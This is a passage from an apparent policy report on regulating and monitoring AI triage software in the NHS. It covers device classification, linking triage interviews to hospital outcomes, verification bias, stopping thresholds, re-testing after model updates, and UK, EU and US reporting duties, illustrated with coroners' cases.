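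Some of the critics have a commercial interest. ORCHA, which sells assessments of health apps, identifies two of them as Hugh Harvey of Hardian Health, a consultancy that helps companies through regulation, and Ana Burman of Flok Health, which provides digital physiotherapy. Stricter rules could bring Hardian more clients and burden Flok's less well-prepared competitors. The comparison with a walking stick still describes the law fairly, and people without such interests share the concern. HTN reports that 61% of respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

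The Royal College of Physicians warned that if regulation depends entirely on a product's declared purpose, regulators may treat similar AI tools for taking notes during consultations differently because of how companies market them. The problem is worse in triage, because removing a diagnosis from the screen can lower the software's regulatory class and make it harder for patients to notice errors in how the software interpreted their answers.

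A Class I manufacturer that self-declares conformity must still hold clinical evidence, and the MHRA can demand to see it and take an unsafe product off the market. But the MHRA generally acts after something has gone wrong, and in triage, patients and their doctors may never connect the harm with the software.

If triage software moved into Class IIa, an independent approved body would review the evidence, but that would not guarantee the evidence was good. The body could accept a figure such as Omaolo's 97.6% "safe" assessments without asking how the researchers had defined "safe". A higher class would achieve more if regulators also specified what every triage company must report, beginning with the number of true emergencies tested and the number missed.

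### Too slow

RAPS reports that Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said notified bodies struggled with the extra work when the EU tightened its rules, and products took "much, much longer to get to market". The MHRA has since decided to let companies certify some lower-risk diagnostic tests themselves, to avoid a similar backlog. The EU is now introducing rules on how quickly notified bodies must work, but these will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027. Morgan Lewis reports that the bodies doubt they have enough staff to comply.

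Delays in certification do more damage with language models than with most devices, such as hip implants, because a model's supplier may be about to withdraw it by the time it is approved. After waiting a year, a triage company may have to launch with that model anyway, or replace it and return to the queue. Meanwhile, people who cannot reach their GP use general chatbots, which need no certificate. Safety is therefore part of the case for faster certification, provided the regulated tool is safer than a chatbot, which a company cannot show without data.

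Pre-agreed change plans avoid much of the delay of reviewing every new model. An approved body could examine the company's test method once, then allow each new model that passed. Most of the delay would fall on the first application, because the body would have to check that the method was good enough to reveal a new model's mistakes.

Rule-making is currently the slowest part of the British system. My NHS GP is due to reach its first 200,000 patients by July 2027 and every user of the NHS App by April 2028. The MHRA will consult in 2027 on whether tools like it are medical devices and how to classify them. If the final rules have the same three-year transition as the current draft, software could be triaging patients throughout England for more than two years before any new requirement for independent checks of its evidence becomes binding.

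## What must be watched after launch

Suppose the software overlooks Alex's swollen calf and books him a test for the following week. Four days later he collapses at home. The hospital doctors treat him for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and have no reason to ask about an app. His GP files the discharge letter, and the triage system records only that he missed his test. Unless somebody compares the letter with the triage record, the company can truthfully say it knows of no harm.

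Complaints and incident reports miss many cases like this, and the cases they do catch are unrepresentative. Someone who waits six hours in A&E with a cold knows what sent them there and may complain, but if a patient dies at home, the family may never learn that the software had questioned them. A company that adjusts its software in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less cautious.

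### What investigators and coroners have found

HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* describes a search for harm from the online forms that GP practices use. The investigators found few serious incidents from general practice in the national reporting system, and few of those mentioned remote care. They also found few cases in coroners' reports. But practice staff described harm and near misses involving the forms, and acknowledged that they had not always reported them.

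The delayed cancer diagnosis was one case that did reach the national system. The patient's first online request mentioned a history of skin cancer, and a GP made a suitable non-urgent referral. The second request described worsening symptoms but left out the history. Administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed the hospital was already following the patient up. A team that reviews each request separately could easily miss this pattern, so reviewers should also track repeat contacts about the same problem.

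Coroners in England and Wales must write a report when an inquest reveals a preventable risk of further deaths. Several recent reports concern NHS Pathways, the scripted system that NHS 111 and many ambulance services use to triage calls. Roman Barr, who was 22, died of an asthma attack in December 2023 after three calls for an ambulance. His father did not understand a scripted question about whether Roman was "a deathly colour", and had explained that his son had darker skin. The call handler never learned that Roman's lips were bluish. The coroner's report, *Roman Barr* (Lee, 2026), concluded that clearer wording would probably have put him in the most urgent category, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him. A review had recommended changing the question, but those responsible for the script did not accept the change.

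HSJ's *Another coroner warns of future deaths if action is not taken* describes the death of Alexander Davidson from sepsis in February 2018, after he had struggled to understand the medical terms that NHS 111 call handlers used. In another case, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026) raised the concern that two triage systems categorised breathing difficulties inconsistently. NHS England had promised a review, but the coroner issued the report because the review had not yet taken place.

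These deaths involved scripts and call handlers, not LLMs. They came to light through inquests, so they help explain how triage fails but not how often. Investigators may take time to examine AI triage. The AI investigation mentioned in HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (September 2026) was into software that listens to hospital consultations and writes notes.

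### Linking every interview to what happened next

A more reliable method than relying on reports is to link every interview, including abandoned ones, to later ambulance calls, emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. The service then looks for serious illness among the people it told to wait. The English study of 98,946 urgent care calls used linked records in a similar way, so the method is feasible.

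At the time of the interview, the software has to store the patient's NHS number, the full conversation, the advice the patient saw, and the version of the model and its instructions. My NHS GP is well placed to do this because people log in to the NHS App. A general chatbot usually doesn't collect identifying details that a hospital could match to patient records.

Next, the team sets the periods over which it will look for harm. A day is long enough to catch most strokes and severe asthma attacks. Heart attacks and serious infections may take a week to appear in the records, and blood clots a month. A delayed cancer diagnosis may take many months. The team should choose these periods before it sees any results, because a short period can make the software look better or worse than it is.

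Chloe Ellis's death shows how records covering only 24 hours can mislead. On 31 August 2024 she told NHS 111 online that she had chest and back pain, was breathless and took the contraceptive pill. The program classified this as a suspected pulmonary embolism and advised her to go to an emergency department, but did not show her the suspected cause. Hospital staff could not see the online result and did not ask about her medication. They diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home, and she died on 3 September. The coroner found that she would probably have lived if staff had learned about the pill (Longstaff, 2025, *Chloe Ellis*). Records covering only the first 24 hours would suggest that the software had sent her to the emergency department unnecessarily, while records covering a week would show that its advice was right and that the danger lay in the handover to the hospital.

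The third step is to decide which later events count as missed emergencies. A broken hip two days after an interview about a cough is probably a coincidence, and so are some heart attacks. In the imaginary service's first 100,000 interviews, 89,150 people received less urgent advice. If one adult in 500 has a heart attack each year, about three of those people would have one in the following week by chance. Clinicians should therefore review the possible misses without knowing whether a person or software did the triage, and judge whether the emergency had already begun or a better interview could have revealed it. Comparing the results with those from practices that don't use the software helps with cases the clinicians can't resolve.

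The team reports each count with its denominator, because a company could present the same 50 missed emergencies as 5% of all emergencies or as 0.06% of the people told to wait.

Heavy use of a triage system produces no evidence on its safety unless someone studies it. Alamoudi and colleagues report that Babyl, a national service in Rwanda, used AI to help triage patients in almost 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to 2023, but none of the four studies in their review came from that service.

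### How checking only escalated cases flatters the software

Linking records takes money and permission, so a team may prefer to check only the patients whom the software sent to A&E, since hospitals have already examined them and can say which of them had emergencies. But the emergencies that the software missed are among the patients it didn't send there. Checking one group more thoroughly than the other is called verification bias, and it can make poor software look nearly perfect.

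The table uses the same 100,000 interviews, in which the software recognised 950 of 1,000 emergencies. It assumes that one miss in ten leads to a complaint or an incident report, and that linked records reveal nine misses in ten.

| What the team checks | Recognised emergencies it finds | Missed emergencies it finds | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sent to A&E | 950 | 0 | 100% |
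| People sent to A&E, plus complaints and incident reports | 950 | 5 | 99.5% |
| People sent to A&E, plus a random tenth of everyone else | 950 | About 5, representing 50 | 95% |
| Linked records for everyone | 950 | 45 | 95.5% |

The true sensitivity is 95%. Adding cases that the software flagged as uncertain would not remove the bias, because the mistakes it made with high confidence would still be missing.

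A random sample corrects the bias but gives a rough estimate. If the team finds five misses in a tenth of the less urgent cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Reading that tenth, about 8,900 conversations, would take about 740 hours at five minutes each. The sample is still worth having alongside linked records, because reviewers can ring patients and find those who became seriously ill but never went to hospital. They can also find dangerous gaps in the questions before anyone is harmed.

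Partial checking is common in published research as well. The Dutch study of the app "Should I see a doctor?" compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of its 4,456 participants. If those 126 differed from the rest, the app's measured accuracy may not apply to its other users.

Reviewers also need to check whether important information reached the notes. Derek Burt, who was 81, died in May 2025 after a blood vessel ruptured at his ankle. A careline operator told the ambulance service's call handler that he had been bleeding for 20 minutes and was not responding normally, and that his wife was bedbound. None of this went into the notes that a clinician later used to review the call. An audit still found the call 95% compliant, which led the coroner to question the quality of the auditing (Taylor, 2026, *Derek Burt*). Someone who checks an AI interview only against its list of required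 questions could likewise approve one that left a critical fact out of the notes.

### Signals and stopping rules

A safety team needs several measures, because a change that improves one can worsen another. These thresholds are illustrations for the imaginary service.

| Signal | How to measure it | What would trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | Linked records and the random sample | More than 61 in a month, or one death after the software told a patient with a reported red flag to wait |
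| Over-triage | Share of people sent to A&E who needed no urgent care | A rise of a quarter above the launch level, lasting four weeks |
| Abandoned interviews | Share of people who leave before receiving advice, and what happens to them | A sudden rise, or a higher rate of emergencies among those who leave |
| Advice not followed | People sent to A&E with no visit in the next 24 hours | A rise after a change in wording, or a much higher rate in one group |
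| Results by patient group | All of the above by age, sex, ethnicity, language and disability | A gap wider than the limit set before launch |

The limit of 61 is based on the expected number of misses. With 10,000 emergencies a year and a miss rate of 5%, the service would miss about 42 a month on average, and chance alone would very rarely push the count above 61. If the miss rate doubled to 10%, the monthly count would rise to about 83 and almost certainly exceed the limit. At 7%, it would exceed the limit in only about one month in three, so the team should also watch the running total. With a tenth as many patients, either change would take much longer to detect.

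Hospital and death records can take weeks to arrive, but the team can count how many patients received each type of advice the same day. The imaginary service conducts about 2,740 interviews a day and sends about 300 people to A&E. If the number sent to A&E fell to 240 the day after an update, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. The team could investigate before it knew whether anyone had been harmed.

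Some signals need careful interpretation. In the San Francisco study, 53% of people the tool classed as emergencies made no recorded visit to the emergency department within 48 hours. Phoning a sample of them would have helped to show why.

Stopping the whole service would send patients back to a phone queue that may no longer have enough staff, so the team might pause only part of it. They could restore the previous version, stop the software from advising self-care for chest pain while still letting it send people to A&E, or require a clinician's approval for every less urgent disposition. The team should close the service if it can't find the cause of a fault or can't limit it to one group of symptoms. The clinical safety officer needs authority to do any of this immediately, without asking the people responsible for sales. The practices also need enough staff on call to take over, or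 the officer will hesitate to use that authority.

All thresholds should be in the safety case before launch, because afterwards a team under commercial or political pressure can find a reason to treat each bad month as an exception.

### When the model changes

The results in a safety case apply only to the version of the software that was tested. A new language model may ask different questions, interpret the same answer differently or change which patients are told to seek care today rather than next week. The miss rate measured for the old version may therefore not hold for the new one. Even new instructions for the same model can change the results. In the SymptomAI study, they made the diagnoses more accurate.

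Past failures make a good first test. Kenneth Cully, who was 82, died in September 2025 after ringing 999 about a bleeding foot. Yorkshire Ambulance Service has since switched to NHS Pathways, and it checked whether the new system would recognise the danger in a similar call. It found that the system had no question about whether the bleeding was under control. In *Kenneth Cully*, the coroner, Harris (2026), did not find that a higher priority would have saved him, since no ambulance was close enough. But the missing question could delay help for someone else. When the ambulance service first raised the problem, NHS Pathways appeared to have misunderstood it, so a team that finds a fault also needs a way to get the supplier to act on it.

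How much to re-test depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests before patients use it |
|---|---|
| Wording of a question or of the advice | Tests with patients, including people with limited English |
| A new red-flag rule | Cases involving that symptom, and a count of extra A&E referrals |
| New instructions for the language model | All past misses, a large set of unseen emergencies and live simulated interviews |
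| A new language model | All the tests above, results by patient group, and a staged release with new counts |
| Opening hours or closures of local services | Checks that the software no longer sends patients to places that can't see them |

The last row involves no change to the software. Shaw and colleagues note that appropriate triage depends on up-to-date directories of local services.

A staged release limits the harm from a bad update but slows the collection of evidence. If 5% of the imaginary service's patients use the new version, it will handle about 42 emergencies a month and take seven months to reach 300. At 25%, it will take about six weeks. If a company's supplier replaces the model every few months, the company may never collect enough evidence at 5%. The company should negotiate the right to keep using a fixed version, with enough notice to test the next one.

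The team should also check for unannounced changes to the supplier's system. It can run the same few hundred test conversations every day and compare the dispositions. A language model's outputs vary a little from run to run, so the team first needs to know how much variation is normal. A larger shift suggests that the supplier's system has changed. The team can then restore the old version or add clinicians' review while it investigates.

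### What the law requires

Since 16 June 2025, medical device manufacturers in Great Britain have needed a written plan for post-market surveillance, the legal duty to collect and act on safety information once a device is in use. MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025) explains that the plan must cover how the company gathers and analyses data, reports incidents and corrects faults. The company must also follow public information about the safety of similar products. If researchers find that one triage chatbot misses asthma attacks, companies with similar chatbots should check whether theirs do too.

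Manufacturers have 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days to report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* (2025) counts delayed diagnosis as indirect harm, and tells companies to report incidents that might have led to death or serious harm, even if they didn't. According to MHRA guidance reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, indirect harm is the most probable result when medical software goes wrong. A triage company therefore can't meet its reporting duty by looking only for patients its product harmed directly, which was the test in eConsult's safety case.

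Companies must also report a significant increase in incidents above thresholds they set in advance, so a team can use the figures in its stopping rules as legal reporting thresholds.

The reporting deadlines start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of an incident. The rules call for comprehensive real-world data but don't specifically require a triage company to link its interviews to hospital and death records. A company that doesn't look for missed emergencies may therefore learn of few that it has to report.

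The duties also depend on the product's class. The maker of a Class I device has three years from launch to write its first surveillance report and must then update it at least every three years, but sends it to the MHRA only on request. The maker of a Class IIa device must produce a report every two years, and an approved body reviews it. These duties probably do not apply to software that only directs people to a service, because the MHRA's *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* treats it as unlikely to be a device. The National Commission's proposal for monitoring throughout a product's life would go further than the current rules.

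The EU's rules are similar, though the law firm Baker McKenzie warns that the two sets are not identical. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the same, and makers of Class IIa devices must also update their safety reports at least every two years. The AI Act will add a separate monitoring duty for high-risk systems. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The FDA can also order surveillance studies for some devices. But it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against simple symptom questionnaires, so their makers may never file a report.

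### What the Oxford evaluation will measure

Shaw and colleagues' evaluation of AI triage, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), will mainly study how the tools fit into the NHS. The team plans in-depth interviews with 25 to 30 patients, health workers, officials, regulators and suppliers. It will also observe six to eight practice staff using the tools, including at two of NHS England's pilot sites if those sites consent. The team will then hold five workshops to work out what good AI triage would look like over the next three to five years and how to achieve it.

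These methods can reveal what linked records can't. A receptionist may show how she works around a confusing alert, or describe a near miss that nobody reported. Patients may explain why they abandoned an interview. The team will also attend community workshops with people who struggle to get care because of language, digital exclusion or complicated social needs.

Shaw and colleagues' study will not follow patients to count missed emergencies. They write that it "does not focus on metrics and evaluation frameworks", although they will draw lessons for people who design them. Any monitoring guidance it produces will therefore rest on interviews, workshops and existing research, without new data on how often the tools fail. The literature review excludes studies of children, whose parents will often type the answers, and papers that report only a tool's technical performance, such as its sensitivity.

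The Manchester trial of Patchs will provide more data, but its main outcome is delay, so it won't fill this gap. If NHS England wants to know how many emergencies My NHS GP misses, it will have to commission the record linkage separately. Before the London launch, it should also specify in the supplier's contract which data the software must save, because nobody can reconstruct an unsaved conversation.
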